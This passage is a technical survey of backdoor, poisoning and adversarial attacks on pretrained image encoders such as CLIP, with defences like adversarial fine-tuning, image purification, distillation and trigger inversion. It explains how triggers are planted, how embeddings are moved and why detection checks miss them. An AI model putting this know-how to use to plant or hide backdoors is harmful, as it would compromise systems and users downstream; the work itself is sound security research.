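The drawback is that the attacker can't choose the class in advance. Every head assigns some label to the vector, but which label depends on the head's decision boundaries, which are set later when the user trains it.

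With two classes, a partial remedy is to use two triggers, one that produces the vector v and another that produces −v. If a linear head computes w·z + b for an embedding z and chooses the class by the sign, the two triggers give w·v + b and −w·v + b. These have opposite signs whenever |w·v| > |b|, so each class has its own trigger. The attacker still has to submit a test image to find out which trigger produces which class.

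With more classes, a few invented vectors may miss the class the attacker wants. Wang and colleagues plotted NeuBA's vectors with the embeddings of CIFAR-10 images and found none among the dogs, although the embeddings of dog photographs from the web did fall there. A reference image lets the attacker choose a vector whose label they can predict without seeing the head.

### What changes when the user trains on a tampered encoder

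In these experiments, the user trains the head on embeddings from the tampered encoder, whereas in attacks that alter only the image, the head is trained on an untampered one. The head therefore adapts to the tampering. If the tampering shifted the embeddings of all dog images together, the head would learn their new position. The attack therefore has to move the embedding of the chosen image, or of the images carrying the trigger, relative to those of the labelled photographs. BadEncoder and TransTroj keep ordinary embeddings nearly fixed, so the user trains almost the same head as they would on a clean encoder.

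Training the head could also undo part of the attack. If the user's labelled photographs included the chosen cat, correctly labelled, the head would be trained on an embedding that lies among the dogs' embeddings but is labelled "cat". In Yeh and colleagues' voting formula, a labelled image that the head gets badly wrong has a large weight, so this photograph would count heavily towards "cat" for nearby embeddings. The PoisonedEncoder experiments don't cover this case, because their chosen images were test images.

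These attacks don't need to transfer between encoders, because the user runs the encoder that the attacker changed. One tampered encoder can also support several attacks at once. Jia and colleagues planted three triggers for three tasks in the same encoder, with success rates of 93%, 100% and 100%. However, the attacker depends on the user choosing that encoder, or on its developer collecting the poisoned pictures.

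PoisonedEncoder does not change the chosen photograph, so no limit on pixel changes applies and people still see a cat. The trigger attacks change the image at the time of use. BadEncoder adds a plainly visible white square. TransTroj adds a pattern that is faint at its usual strength, but the attack works much less well when the limit on colour changes drops from 10 to 3.

The target class must still be among the task's labels, even though Wang and colleagues call TransTroj task-agnostic. They show that one trigger for "sunflower" works in three tasks that all include sunflowers.

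## What independent judges see in the altered images

After an attacker has moved the cat photograph's embedding next to a terrier's, people still see a cat. The alteration may have added features of dog photographs, such as faint patterns that people overlook, or it may have exploited a quirk of one encoder that has nothing to do with dogs. We can't use the attacked encoder to find out which, because the attacker optimised its similarity score. We need an independent judge, either another network or a person.

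### Pairs that look different but share an embedding

Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, took two random photographs x₁ and x₂ and adjusted x₁ to minimise

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖

where R(x) is the output of a classifier's second-to-last layer, or the embedding if someone reuses the classifier as an encoder. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the result tended to look almost identical to x₁, although its embedding nearly matched that of x₂. Sabour and colleagues had seen much the same in 2015.

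They then repeated the procedure on a robust ResNet-50, which had trained on images altered to mislead it. The alterations had a straight-line length of at most 3, which in a 224-by-224-pixel picture is a typical change of up to about two levels per colour value on the 0-to-255 scale. This time, the images that matched the embedding of x₂ also looked like x₂. The same happened when the procedure started from random noise, and when x₂ belonged to a class the network had never trained on.

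When Engstrom and colleagues limited the size of δ, the ordinary network's embedding still came close to the target with little change to the picture. The robust network's embedding stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than 3, so its resistance extended well beyond the changes it had trained on. Even under a tight limit, where the match was poor, the altered picture showed some recognisable features of x₂.

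An image apparently has to look something like a terrier to get a terrier's embedding from the robust network, but not from the ordinary one. Robust training is the likely cause of this difference, because the two networks shared an architecture, training data and training schedule. However, the only evidence about appearance is example pictures that the researchers judged themselves.

### A separate classifier as the judge

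In *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?*, Yang and Zhou measured the target content in the altered images instead of inspecting them. They used the attack described earlier, which aims at a caption naming the target class, on CLIP, SigLIP and four versions of CLIP fine-tuned to resist small changes (FARE, TeCoA, PMG and TRADES). The attack could change each colour value by at most 4, 16 or 64 levels. The largest limit, 64, is a quarter of the full range and far more than attackers usually allow.

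The judge was a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels, which differs from the six encoders in both architecture and training method. For each altered image, Yang and Zhou calculated how much the attack had raised the judge's output for the target class relative to the other classes. They made the same calculation for 16 randomly chosen wrong classes and subtracted the average, to avoid counting changes that raise many classes at once.

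The resulting evidence score is logarithmic. A score of 0 means the attack raised the target class's odds no more than any other class's, and a score of 1 means it multiplied the target's odds by about 2.7 relative to those of a typical other class.

To measure how real target content scores, they blended each photograph with a real picture of the target class. The score rose steadily with the target picture's share of the blend. Before the main tests, they set the reference level at 5.37, the score for an equal blend, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 215. The table shows the average scores for 300 pairs of an image and a target class.

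| Encoder | Evidence, 4 levels | Evidence, 16 levels | Evidence, 64 levels | Cosine to target caption, 64 levels | Target in judge's top five, 64 levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.66 | 0.49 | 2% |
| SigLIP | 0.08 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 1% |
| FARE | 0.33 | 2.31 | 3.29 | 0.38 | 18% |
| TRADES | 0.37 | 2.87 | 4.30 | 0.32 | 21% |
| PMG | 0.39 | 3.07 | 4.90 | 0.32 | 26% |
| TeCoA | 0.28 | 2.97 | 4.98 | 0.32 | 27% |

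At 4 levels, the altered images showed only a trace of the target class, whichever encoder the attack used. At 16 and 64 levels, images made on robust encoders showed far more of it than those made on ordinary CLIP, and all eight planned comparisons between the two kinds favoured the robust encoder. This fits what Engstrom and colleagues saw. An attacker has to add something to the picture that another network also recognises in order to move a robust encoder's embedding.

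No average reached the reference level of 5.37, which came from one sample of half-and-half blends. The closest was 5.24, for TeCoA at 64 levels in an earlier run on a slightly different set of photographs. That is only 2.4% short, and the reference level is less certain than that, since two other samples of blends gave 5.71 and 4.65. Three of the 27 averages exceed 4.65 and none exceeds 5.71, so Yang and Zhou sensibly leave open whether any average reaches the level of the blends. The answer has little bearing on inconspicuous attacks, because the near misses all needed the widest limit.

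The attacked encoder's own similarity score was a poor guide to the evidence. For FARE and TeCoA, images that gained more similarity also tended to gain more evidence, with rank correlations between 0.24 and 0.51. For ordinary CLIP, the correlations were between −0.04 and 0, so a rise in CLIP similarity under attack is almost no help in predicting whether another network will detect more of the target class in the image.

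Comparing similarities between encoders is no more useful. Yang and Zhou predicted that judges would find less evidence of the target in images altered for encoders with higher similarity, but they found no relation in either direction across six encoders. CLIP's images had the highest similarity to the target captions and showed little evidence of the target, while SigLIP's had the lowest similarity and showed the least evidence.

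Running a standard attack for 100 steps instead of 20 raised CLIP's similarity at the widest limit from 0.49 to 0.63 but lowered the evidence from 0.75 to 0.61.

The ResNet-50 judge may miss patterns that only transformers use. Zhang and colleagues found that pictures altered on a CLIP transformer almost never fooled ResNet encoders, so CLIP's low scores could partly reflect the difference in architecture. But a second judge, a vision transformer trained on labels, gave the same ordering at 16 and 64 levels. The four robust versions also come from different training recipes, so this comparison alone can't isolate the effect of robust training.

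### Nearly blank images

Any photograph might contain something that resembles the target, so Gupta, Pandya and colleagues (2026) started from a white canvas in *SPOOK*. Their program picks one of the canvas's 150,528 colour values at random, replaces it with a random value, and keeps the change only if the cosine similarity to the target rises. After 50,000 attempts, it had changed about 440 values for OpenCLIP, an openly available version of CLIP, and about 920 for DINOv3. The results look like white pictures with a few coloured dots.

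The target was either a caption or the average embedding of the photographs in a class. Gupta and colleagues then ranked 1,000 possible targets by their similarity to the dotted picture.

| Encoder and target | Cosine, blank canvas | Cosine, dotted canvas | Cosine, real photographs | Target ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP, class name in a caption | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 94.1% |
| OpenCLIP, captions of one photograph | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.34 | 87.6% |
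| DINOv3, average embedding of a class | −0.04 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 85.8% |

For OpenCLIP, the dotted pictures were on average more similar to a class's caption than real photographs of that class were. When the same number of dots had random positions and colours, the target ranked first 0.1% of the time, the rate expected by chance.

Other encoders, used as judges, detected almost none of the similarity to the target. DINOv3 ranked the target first for 0.6% of the pictures made for OpenCLIP, and OpenCLIP ranked it first for 0.2% of those made for DINOv3. Even between two OpenCLIP models with different patch sizes, the rates were 1.1% and 0.4%. The target's median rank was between 176 and 449, compared with about 500 by chance, so the encoders may share a little signal, but nearly all of the similarity is specific to the encoder for which the program placed the dots.

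Gupta and colleagues also mixed the dotted pictures with real pictures of the target. The similarity often dropped sharply before it recovered, and they conclude that the two kinds of picture achieve their similarity to the target in different ways. This is plausible, but mixing also fades the dots and fills in the white background, which the method depends on. When they started from dense random noise instead, the target ranked first at most 0.2% of the time. In a test with 64 targets each, ordinary JPEG compression cut the success rate from 94% to 14% for class captions and from 83% to 0% for DINOv3.

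These pictures are the clearest case of a quirk. The earlier proofs place no limits on their embeddings, because no natural photograph produces such an image. High similarity here fails to indicate a label because training never tied similarity to content in that region. (Gupta and colleagues didn't ask people whether they could recognise anything in the dots, so the claim that nothing is there rests on their own inspection and on the other encoders.)

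### Patterns that teach a class

An altered cat photograph is much closer to natural images than a dotted canvas is. There is also good evidence that alterations to photographs can carry real information about the target class. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, meaning it tends to agree with the label. A useful feature is non-robust if small, deliberate changes to the images can remove or reverse that agreement.

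To test whether classifiers rely on such features, they altered each training photograph slightly until an ordinary classifier output some other class, then relabelled the photograph with that class. A photograph of a cat altered towards "dog" was labelled "dog", so nearly every label looked wrong to a person. They trained a new network on these images alone and tested it on unaltered photographs with their true labels.

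| Training images | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original photographs and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered, new class fixed by the true class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups ImageNet classes into a few broad ones, such as "dog" and "bird". Random guessing on CIFAR-10 would give 10% accuracy. The bottom row is the strongest evidence, despite its lower accuracy. In that row, every cat might be labeled "dog" and every dog "frog". A network that learned from the visible animals would classify the test set's cats as dogs and be wrong almost every time, so the 43.7% accuracy must come from the alterations. The middle row is less clear evidence, because an alteration can also slightly strengthen visible features of the new class. Gabriel Goh examined this effect and found that it accounts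 for a small amount of the accuracy.

In another experiment, which even more closely resembles an attack on an encoder, Ilyas and colleagues started from an unrelated photograph, changed it until its embedding in an ordinary classifier matched that of a training image, and gave it the training image's label. The altered images mostly looked like the photographs they started from. A new network trained on them still classified ordinary test photographs well, though it had almost no resistance to attack. Matching the embeddings of dog images, for example, had evidently added enough information about dogs to the pictures for another network to learn the class.

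A simple model shows how a picture can hold a lot of information that nobody sees. Suppose each photograph contains 10,000 faint patterns, and each pattern has an average strength of 0.02 in dog photographs and −0.02 in cat photographs, with a standard deviation of 1. A single pattern identifies the animal correctly 50.8% of the time. If the patterns vary independently, their average has a standard deviation of only 0.01 and identifies the animal correctly about 98% of the time. An attacker can turn a typical cat's average into a typical dog's by raising the strength of every pattern by 0.04, a small fraction of its natural variation.

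In natural photographs, this average and the visible animal nearly always indicate the same label, so an encoder can rely on either and similarity will still predict the label. Nothing in training favors the one that people use. The attacker changes the faint patterns but not the visible animal, so the two indicate different labels, which hardly ever happens in natural photographs.

This can be consistent with the near-zero scores that Yang and Zhou measured for CLIP, because the two experiments test different things. In Yang and Zhou's first run at 4 levels, CLIP's average score was 0.17, with a confidence interval above zero. That multiplies the target's odds by about 1.2, far too little to change the judge's answer for one image. A network that trains on tens of thousands of images can still learn from a weak signal if it points the same way in all of them. The alterations also came from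 different kinds of models. Ilyas and colleagues used classifiers trained on the same labels as the test, while CLIP learned from captions.

Some alterations carry no useful features. Preetum Nakkiran constructed alterations that fool a network but don't transfer to others, and a new network can't learn a good classifier from them. Transfer may therefore help to distinguish alterations that carry useful features from those that don't. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The architectures that learned the most from these images were also the ones that the ResNet-50's altered images fooled most often. Five architectures is a small sample, but one would expect this pattern if networks share faint features of the classes.

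By that standard, Lei and colleagues' SimCLR images, which transferred well to other encoders, probably carry some features of the target class, and the dotted canvases carry hardly any. But Ilyas and colleagues tested only supervised classifiers. Training a new network on images relabelled according to a self-supervised encoder's embeddings would test the idea directly.

### Human judgments

If faint patterns really belong to the target class, people might respond to them too. Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, reported that people can anticipate machines' labels for adversarial images, including pictures that resemble television static. Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, found that agreement between people and machines was weak and very uneven. They attribute much of it to educated guesses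 based on superficial features such as colour and on the short list of answers on offer. When they controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. Many of the images in these studies were plainly artificial, so the results are weak evidence about how people see slightly altered photographs.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) altered photographs by 32 levels to make ten networks confuse two classes, such as cat and dog. A filter in front of the networks imitated the blur of the human eye. Thirty-eight people saw each picture for about 63 milliseconds, followed by flickering noise, and pressed one of two buttons. As a control, the researchers turned the pattern of changes upside down before adding it to the picture, which keeps its strength but destroys most of its effect on networks.

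People made more errors on the altered pictures than on the controls. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) analyzed the same data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* and found a difference of 4 to 9 percentage points. They point out that changes this large may cover details that people need. In a version of the cat-and-dog test without a time limit, people made errors on 13.5% of the altered pictures and 8.9% of the controls, so covered details could explain part of the effect.

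Their own experiments used changes of 2 to 16 levels and let people look for as long as they liked. Participants saw two altered versions of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class, such as a cat. In the most convincing experiment, with 389 participants, the photograph showed neither of the classes being tested. For example, the networks' alterations pushed one version of an omelette towards "cat" and the other towards "truck". Some questions asked which version looked more like a cat, and others asked about a truck. If people had merely preferred the sharper picture, they would have chosen the same one for both questions.

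People's choices shifted with the question, in the direction the networks predicted. Across three such experiments, their choices matched the alteration about 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, and the effect grew with the size of the change. In the two-class experiment, changes of only 2 levels had a tiny but statistically reliable effect, with choices matching the alteration 52% of the time. For a network that wasn't used to make the alterations, the figure was 85.3%.

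When participants compared versions of a photograph altered using vision transformers and convolutional networks, they also tended to pick the transformer's version as more like the target class. The transformers' alterations followed the edges in the photograph more closely, and people's preferences correlated weakly with the strength of those edges.

The gap between 52% and 85.3% suggests that people and networks use some of the same evidence but weigh it very differently. People made few mistakes when Veerabadran and colleagues showed them a single altered photograph and asked what was in it, even with changes of 16 levels. The altered cat may therefore contain slight evidence of "dog" that both people and networks can detect, but its true label is still "cat".

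## Tests of defences

If these attacks work by moving an embedding, holding the embedding in place should protect the label. A defence that kept the label correct even though the embedding still moved to the reference would count against this explanation. But an attacker who knows about a defence may adapt to it. A good result against an attacker who ignores the defence shows only that the old attack no longer works, so it matters whether the testers computed their attacks with the defence in mind.

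### Training the encoder to resist small changes

Developers usually make a robust encoder by adversarial fine-tuning. At each step, they search for the small change to each training image that does the most damage to the current encoder, then adjust the weights to reduce that damage. Two common methods for fine-tuning CLIP this way, TeCoA and FARE, define damage differently.

TeCoA uses labels. It compares the altered image's embedding with one caption per class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and the damage is the cross-entropy loss of this zero-shot classifier. FARE needs no labels. Nguyen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Adversarially Robust Model Experts in Vision-Language Models*, write its damage as

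max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of ‖E(x + δ) − E₀(x)‖²

where E is the encoder in training and E₀ is a frozen copy of the original. Suppose training brings this distance below 1 for both the cat and the terrier photograph, whose original embeddings were 10 apart. The altered cat is then within 1 of the cat's original embedding, and the terrier's new embedding is within 1 of its old one, so the attacker can't get closer to the terrier than 8. (Nothing guarantees the same distance for photographs outside the training set.)

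FARE tests the explanation more cleanly because its training only restricts how far embeddings move. Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned a large CLIP encoder on ImageNet with each recipe, allowing image changes of up to 4/255 per colour value. They attacked each encoder at the same limit with AutoAttack, a standard set of attacks, and counted any wrong label as a successful attack. Their own method, CARE, trains a TeCoA-style and a FARE-style encoder side by side, keeps their outputs on clean images similar, and averages their weights.

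| Encoder | ImageNet, clean (%) | ImageNet, attacked (%) | 13 other datasets, clean (%) | 13 other datasets, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 74.9 | 0.0 | 73.1 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 75.2 | 44.3 | 54.2 | 31.9 |
| FARE | 70.4 | 33.3 | 61.1 | 32.4 |
| CARE | 78.1 | 47.1 | 62.2 | 34.5 |

Restricting how far the embedding moves, without using any labels, raised accuracy under attack from zero to about a third. This is good evidence that the movement causes the misclassification. TeCoA, which trained on ImageNet's class names, does better on ImageNet but loses more accuracy on unattacked images from other datasets.

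The protection is weakest where classes are hardest to tell apart. FARE's accuracy fell from 96% to 74% on the ten broad classes of STL10, from 87% to 51% on pet breeds and from 64% to 13% on car models. The margin condition predicts this pattern, since a small change in an embedding can move it from one car model to another. The larger number of classes probably contributes too.

FARE also keeps the embeddings of clean pictures close to the originals, so it can replace the encoder in a system built for CLIP. Nguyen and colleagues put the CLIP and FARE encoders into LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about pictures, and tried to force answers such as "Maybe". On one set of questions, attacks at 4/255 reduced accuracy from 74.5% to 0% with CLIP and from 68.3% to 30.5% with FARE.

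The protection also depends on how much the attacker can change the image. A FARE encoder trained at a limit of 2/255 kept 46% accuracy on ImageNet under attacks at that limit, but only 17% at 4/255, where the changes are slightly more visible.

### How strong the test attack is

In *Finetune Like You Pretrain*, Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several training recipes on a smaller CLIP encoder and 14 datasets, with perturbations limited to 1/255. They tested each recipe with AutoAttack and with ten steps of PGD, which repeatedly adjusts the pixels along the gradient. Their own recipe, AdvFLYP, takes a million captioned pictures from the web, alters each one to spoil the match with its caption, and trains the encoder to restore the match.

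| Recipe | Clean (%) | PGD (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 62.0 | 3.1 | 0.05 |
| FARE | 59.5 | 21.9 | 21.0 |
| TeCoA | 51.4 | 33.8 | 32.2 |
| TGA-ZSR | 53.3 | 37.9 | 0.07 |
| AdvFLYP, full version | 55.8 | 39.2 | 37.7 |

TGA-ZSR adds a term to TeCoA that keeps the encoder's attention on the parts of the picture relevant to the label. It looks like one of the best defences in the table under PGD, but it fails completely under AutoAttack. This can happen when training makes the gradients misleading, which stops simple attacks but leaves the embedding as easy to move as before.

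The weakness of TGA-ZSR may come from how it was trained rather than from its underlying idea. Xing and colleagues made the altered training images with two-step attacks. When Nguyen and colleagues retrained the method with ten-step attacks and a limit of 4/255, its accuracy on ImageNet under AutoAttack at that limit was 28.8%, about the same as TeCoA's.

The ranking of FARE and TeCoA isn't stable either. *Semantic-aware Adversarial Fine-tuning for CLIP* (2026) reports attacked accuracies of 30.9% for FARE and 31.3% for TeCoA on 15 datasets, also at 1/255. Xing found an 11-point gap. The results probably differ because each group trained the encoders differently, so a single comparison is weak evidence of which recipe is more robust.

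Other defences process each input image instead of changing the encoder's weights. *Contrastive Spectral Rectification* (2026) compares several of these with TeCoA and FARE, but its figures are hard to interpret. On photographs of scenes, it reports 17.2% accuracy for TeCoA without an attack and 17.8% with one. An attack computed on the encoder being tested should lower its accuracy, so either the attacks were computed on the original CLIP or the two figures come from different images. In the first case, the figures under attack wouldn't measure accuracy against an attacker who knows the defence.

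### A bound on what a head inherits

A robust encoder is useful only if its robustness carries over to heads that other people train. Besides the margin condition, which covers one image at a time, Nern and colleagues prove a bound on the average. Let S be the average, over n images from the task, of the furthest that an allowed change can move the embedding:

S = (1/n) Σ max over ‖δ‖ < ε of ‖E(xᵢ + δ) − E(xᵢ)‖

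They call this the adversarial sensitivity score. For a linear head with cross-entropy loss, with probability at least 1 − ρ,

attacked loss − clean loss ≤ 2 w S + C √( log(2/ρ) / 2n )

Here w is the length of the longest class weight vector and C is the largest possible loss. The first term follows from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. If an embedding moves by s, no class score changes by more than ws, and the cross-entropy changes by at most twice the largest score change. The second term accounts for having only a sample of n images.

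The proof assumes a linear head, a bounded loss and images drawn independently from the task's distribution. The encoder and head must be fixed before anyone draws those images, so the head's training images don't qualify. A user can estimate S without labels and before training a head. But the estimate comes from running an attack, which may miss the worst change, so the bound computed from it isn't a strict guarantee.

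The bound is loose in practice. With a robust encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100 and a head trained on CIFAR-10, S was 0.98 and w was 4.4, so the bound allowed the average loss to rise by 8.6, but it rose by 0.74. Penalising large weights cut w to 2.1 and the measured rise to 0.46, as the formula suggests it should.

S also varies widely between kinds of image. A robust encoder pretrained on ImageNet had an S of 1.27 on ImageNet, 2.75 on landscapes and buildings, 15.7 on CIFAR-10 and 53.2 on Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The heads' accuracy under attack on the last three was 85%, 16% and 0%. Nern and colleagues attribute the failures to the difference between ImageNet photographs and small pictures enlarged to the same size. An encoder that is robust on its pretraining images may therefore offer no protection on a user's images.

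Training only the head leaves S unchanged. If the user also fine-tunes the encoder, the theorem still holds, but for the new encoder, whose S nobody knows in advance. The next table shows that fine-tuning on ordinary images can destroy or increase robustness.

| Robust pretraining, then task | Head only: clean, attacked (%) | Full fine-tuning: clean, attacked (%) | S before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
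| CIFAR-100, then CIFAR-10 | 70.9, 42.2 | 94.2, 3.9 | 0.98, 8.93 |
| CIFAR-100, then landscapes | 78.5, 56.8 | 90.1, 7.5 | 1.05, 6.86 |
| ImageNet, then CIFAR-10 | 92.4, 15.8 | 98.6, 38.4 | 15.7, 12.6 |
| ImageNet, then Fashion-MNIST | 87.2, 0 | 95.7, 63.5 | 53.2, 9.0 |

In all four rows, attacked accuracy and S change in opposite directions. The theorem doesn't explain why fine-tuning raises or lowers S, and it doesn't cover heads with hidden layers.

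*Better Representations via Adversarial Training in Pre-Training* (2024) proves a similar result in a simplified model, where each input is a sparse combination of hidden features. An encoder that minimises the ordinary pretraining loss can leave a downstream head vulnerable to attack. Under certain conditions, adversarial pretraining protects the head even if the user trains the head only on unaltered data.

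### Several encoders and a vote by confidence

Fine-tuning for robustness usually lowers clean accuracy. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, published in February 2026, cites Gen-AF, an earlier defence that raised accuracy under attack from 36% to 62% but lowered clean accuracy from 82% to 69%. The paper's method, ZePAD, is designed to avoid this loss by combining three encoders. Two are public encoders pretrained by different methods and then adversarially fine-tuned. The defender trains the third from scratch on clean images from local data. Each encoder has its own head, and the final decision depends on how confident the heads are. The third head should be more confident on clean images and the other two on altered ones, which also gives a way to detect attacks.

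The paper reports that accuracy under attack rose by up to about 73 points. For encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, average clean accuracy barely changed on CIFAR-10 and STL10, but rose from 79% to 95% on traffic signs and from 66% to 95% on house numbers. The gains on traffic signs and house numbers probably come from the third encoder, which was trained on the user's kind of image and would have helped even without an attack. The claim of "zero sacrifice" is true only on average, since one encoder's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell by 3.8 points.

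The attacker in this threat model computes untargeted changes on the public encoder, not on the defender's combined system. An informed attacker could fine-tune the same public encoders, train a substitute for the third, and optimise an image against all of them together. If this worked, confidence would be a poor warning sign, because a head assigns the same confidence to an embedding that perfectly matches the real terrier's as it does to the real one.

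### Cleaning the image first

In *Breaking the Illusion*, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025) leave the encoder unchanged and clean each image before it reaches the encoder. They use a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it with some randomness, which tends to remove faint patterns. They reconstruct each image ten times and take a majority vote on the resulting labels.

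They tested this on pictures that Zhang and colleagues had altered to fool ImageBind. As in one of Zhang's tests, BindDiffusion generates a new picture from the embedding, and a separate classifier labels it. The second column compares the embedding with that of the unaltered photograph.

| Treatment of the altered picture | Cosine to original embedding | Cosine to target | Labelled as target (%) | Labelled correctly (%) |
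|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.72 | 62 | 0 |
| VAE, ten versions and a vote | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0 | 43 |
| VAE, one version | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0 | 22 |
| JPEG compression | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0 | 25 |
| Blurring | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0 | 26 |
| Mirror image | 0.66 | 0.20 | 0 | 17 |

Every treatment moves the embedding away from the target and most of the way back to its original position. The target label then disappears, as the explanation predicts.

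Flipping the picture reduces the attacks' success rate to zero, just as the VAE does, so these attacks were evidently fragile and the zero is weak evidence that the VAE is a good defence. The VAE is better than the simpler treatments at recovering the correct label. It does so 43% of the time, about the same as the 42% for unattacked photographs without any treatment. But a single redrawn version does no better than JPEG compression, so most of the advantage comes from taking a vote across redrawn versions, and the simpler treatments were tested without a vote.

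Akbarian and colleagues describe a setting where the attacker can't optimise through the VAE, but they also test an attacker who does. After 3,000 steps, none of these attacks had reached the required cosine of 0.8 with the target. That threshold is strict, since attacks on the undefended system succeeded at an average of 0.52, and Zhang and colleagues fooled a zero-shot classifier at an average of 0.26. But most of the attacks through the VAE were below 0.19, which is lower than either average.

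The more serious doubt is whether the attack was strong enough. Akbarian and colleagues attribute its failure partly to the VAE disrupting the gradients, but an attacker can work around that. A standard method runs the picture through the VAE but computes the gradient as if the VAE had returned it unchanged, averaging over several random versions. This could work well here because the VAE barely moves the embeddings of clean pictures (their cosine to the originals is 0.93). The TGA-ZSR result shows that a second kind of attack can lead to a very different result.

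### Removing a planted trigger

None of this helps much if the encoder has been tampered with. FARE could preserve the damage, because it trains the encoder to keep each clean image close to the embedding that the original encoder gave it. If poisoning had already moved the cat photograph's embedding among those of dogs, FARE's training would tend to keep it there.

Han, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Can Distillation Mitigate Backdoor Attacks in Pre-trained Encoders?*, try to copy a tampered encoder's useful knowledge without its response to the trigger. They assume the defender has clean copies of 5% of the pretraining images. The defender fine-tunes the tampered encoder on these images and uses the result as a teacher. A second encoder, the student, then learns to reproduce the teacher's internal attention patterns on the same images. None of these images contains the trigger, so the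 student is never directly trained to respond to it.

The student can start with a copy of the tampered encoder's weights, with random weights, or with weights from a short "warm-up" training on the clean images. For BadEncoder's attack on a small CIFAR-10 encoder, the table shows how often the trigger still produced the target class and the average clean accuracy on the three tasks.

| Defence | Traffic signs (%) | House numbers (%) | STL10 (%) | Average clean accuracy (%) |
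|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 99.1 | 99.7 | 75.9 |
| Fine-tuning only | 5.2 | 37.1 | 22.5 | 68.0 |
| Distillation, tampered student | 6.4 | 51.7 | 24.4 | 69.6 |
| Distillation, random student | 5.6 | 35.0 | 11.9 | 70.2 |
| Distillation, warmed-up student | 5.1 | 28.5 | 12.2 | 68.8 |

With the warmed-up student, the average attack success rate fell from 99.2% to 15.3%, and accuracy fell by about 7 points. Fine-tuning alone brought the success rate down to 21.6%, so distillation lowered it only a little further. Starting from the tampered encoder was worse than not distilling.

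About a tenth of the STL10 images belong to the target class, so a rate of 12% there means the trigger has almost stopped working. Han and colleagues attribute the higher rates for house numbers to pictures that contain several digits. The choice of target may also matter, because many house numbers in Jia and colleagues' tests got the target label even with a clean encoder.

The paper's abstract reports a drop from 80.87% to 27.51%, but the two averages cover different attacks. The first includes BadEncoder and a weaker attack that only poisons data, while the second includes only BadEncoder, with the tampered student.

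An attacker who expected distillation would more likely use an attack such as TransTroj, which survives fine-tuning much better than BadEncoder. A teacher fine-tuned from an encoder backdoored this way might still respond to the trigger, but to inherit the backdoor, the student would have to learn that response from clean images.

### Looking for the trigger

A defender can also try to find the trigger, which is called trigger inversion. This normally uses labels, because the defender searches for a small pattern that makes a classifier assign many different images to one class. For an encoder without labels, Han and colleagues instead search for a pattern that makes the embeddings of different images similar. They then train the encoder to ignore that pattern. Against BadEncoder, this left an average attack success rate of 34% and lowered accuracy to 60%, both worse than with plain fine-tuning.

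These figures measure repair. Detecting whether an encoder has a trigger at all also requires a threshold, because clean encoders respond to some patterns too, as Lei and colleagues' fixed pattern showed. The threshold sets how small or effective a pattern must be to count as suspicious, and an attacker who knows it can choose a trigger that doesn't cross it. This kind of search would miss PoisonedEncoder, which moves the embedding of one photograph and uses no trigger.

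### Why a good test score proves little

Training a head on a downloaded encoder and measuring its accuracy on clean photographs is unlikely to reveal an attack. The attacker's chosen photograph probably isn't in the test set, and even if it were, one changed prediction among STL10's 8,000 test images would alter the accuracy by only 0.0125 percentage points. At an accuracy of 72%, the random error from the choice of test images is about 0.5 points, or 40 times as much. A test set of ordinary photographs also won't contain the trigger.

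More test images don't solve this. Even if a head classified 10,000 random photographs without a mistake, its true error rate could be as high as 0.03%, at 95% confidence. An attacker may need only one error, and at that rate a service would make about 3,000 in ten million photographs.

Comparing a file's checksum with the original developer's reveals whether an attacker has republished a tampered copy of a popular encoder. This check uses no averages or photographs, but it can't detect poisoned pretraining data, because the developer's own file is already compromised.

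To check a single photograph, a user could look up its nearest neighbours in two independently trained encoders. If one encoder places a photograph of a cat among terriers and the other places it among cats, that would suggest a problem with the photograph or one of the encoders. Natural photographs will sometimes cause the same disagreement and produce false alarms. An attacker who knows both encoders could also optimise an altered image against both at once, as Zhang and colleagues did with two versions of CLIP.
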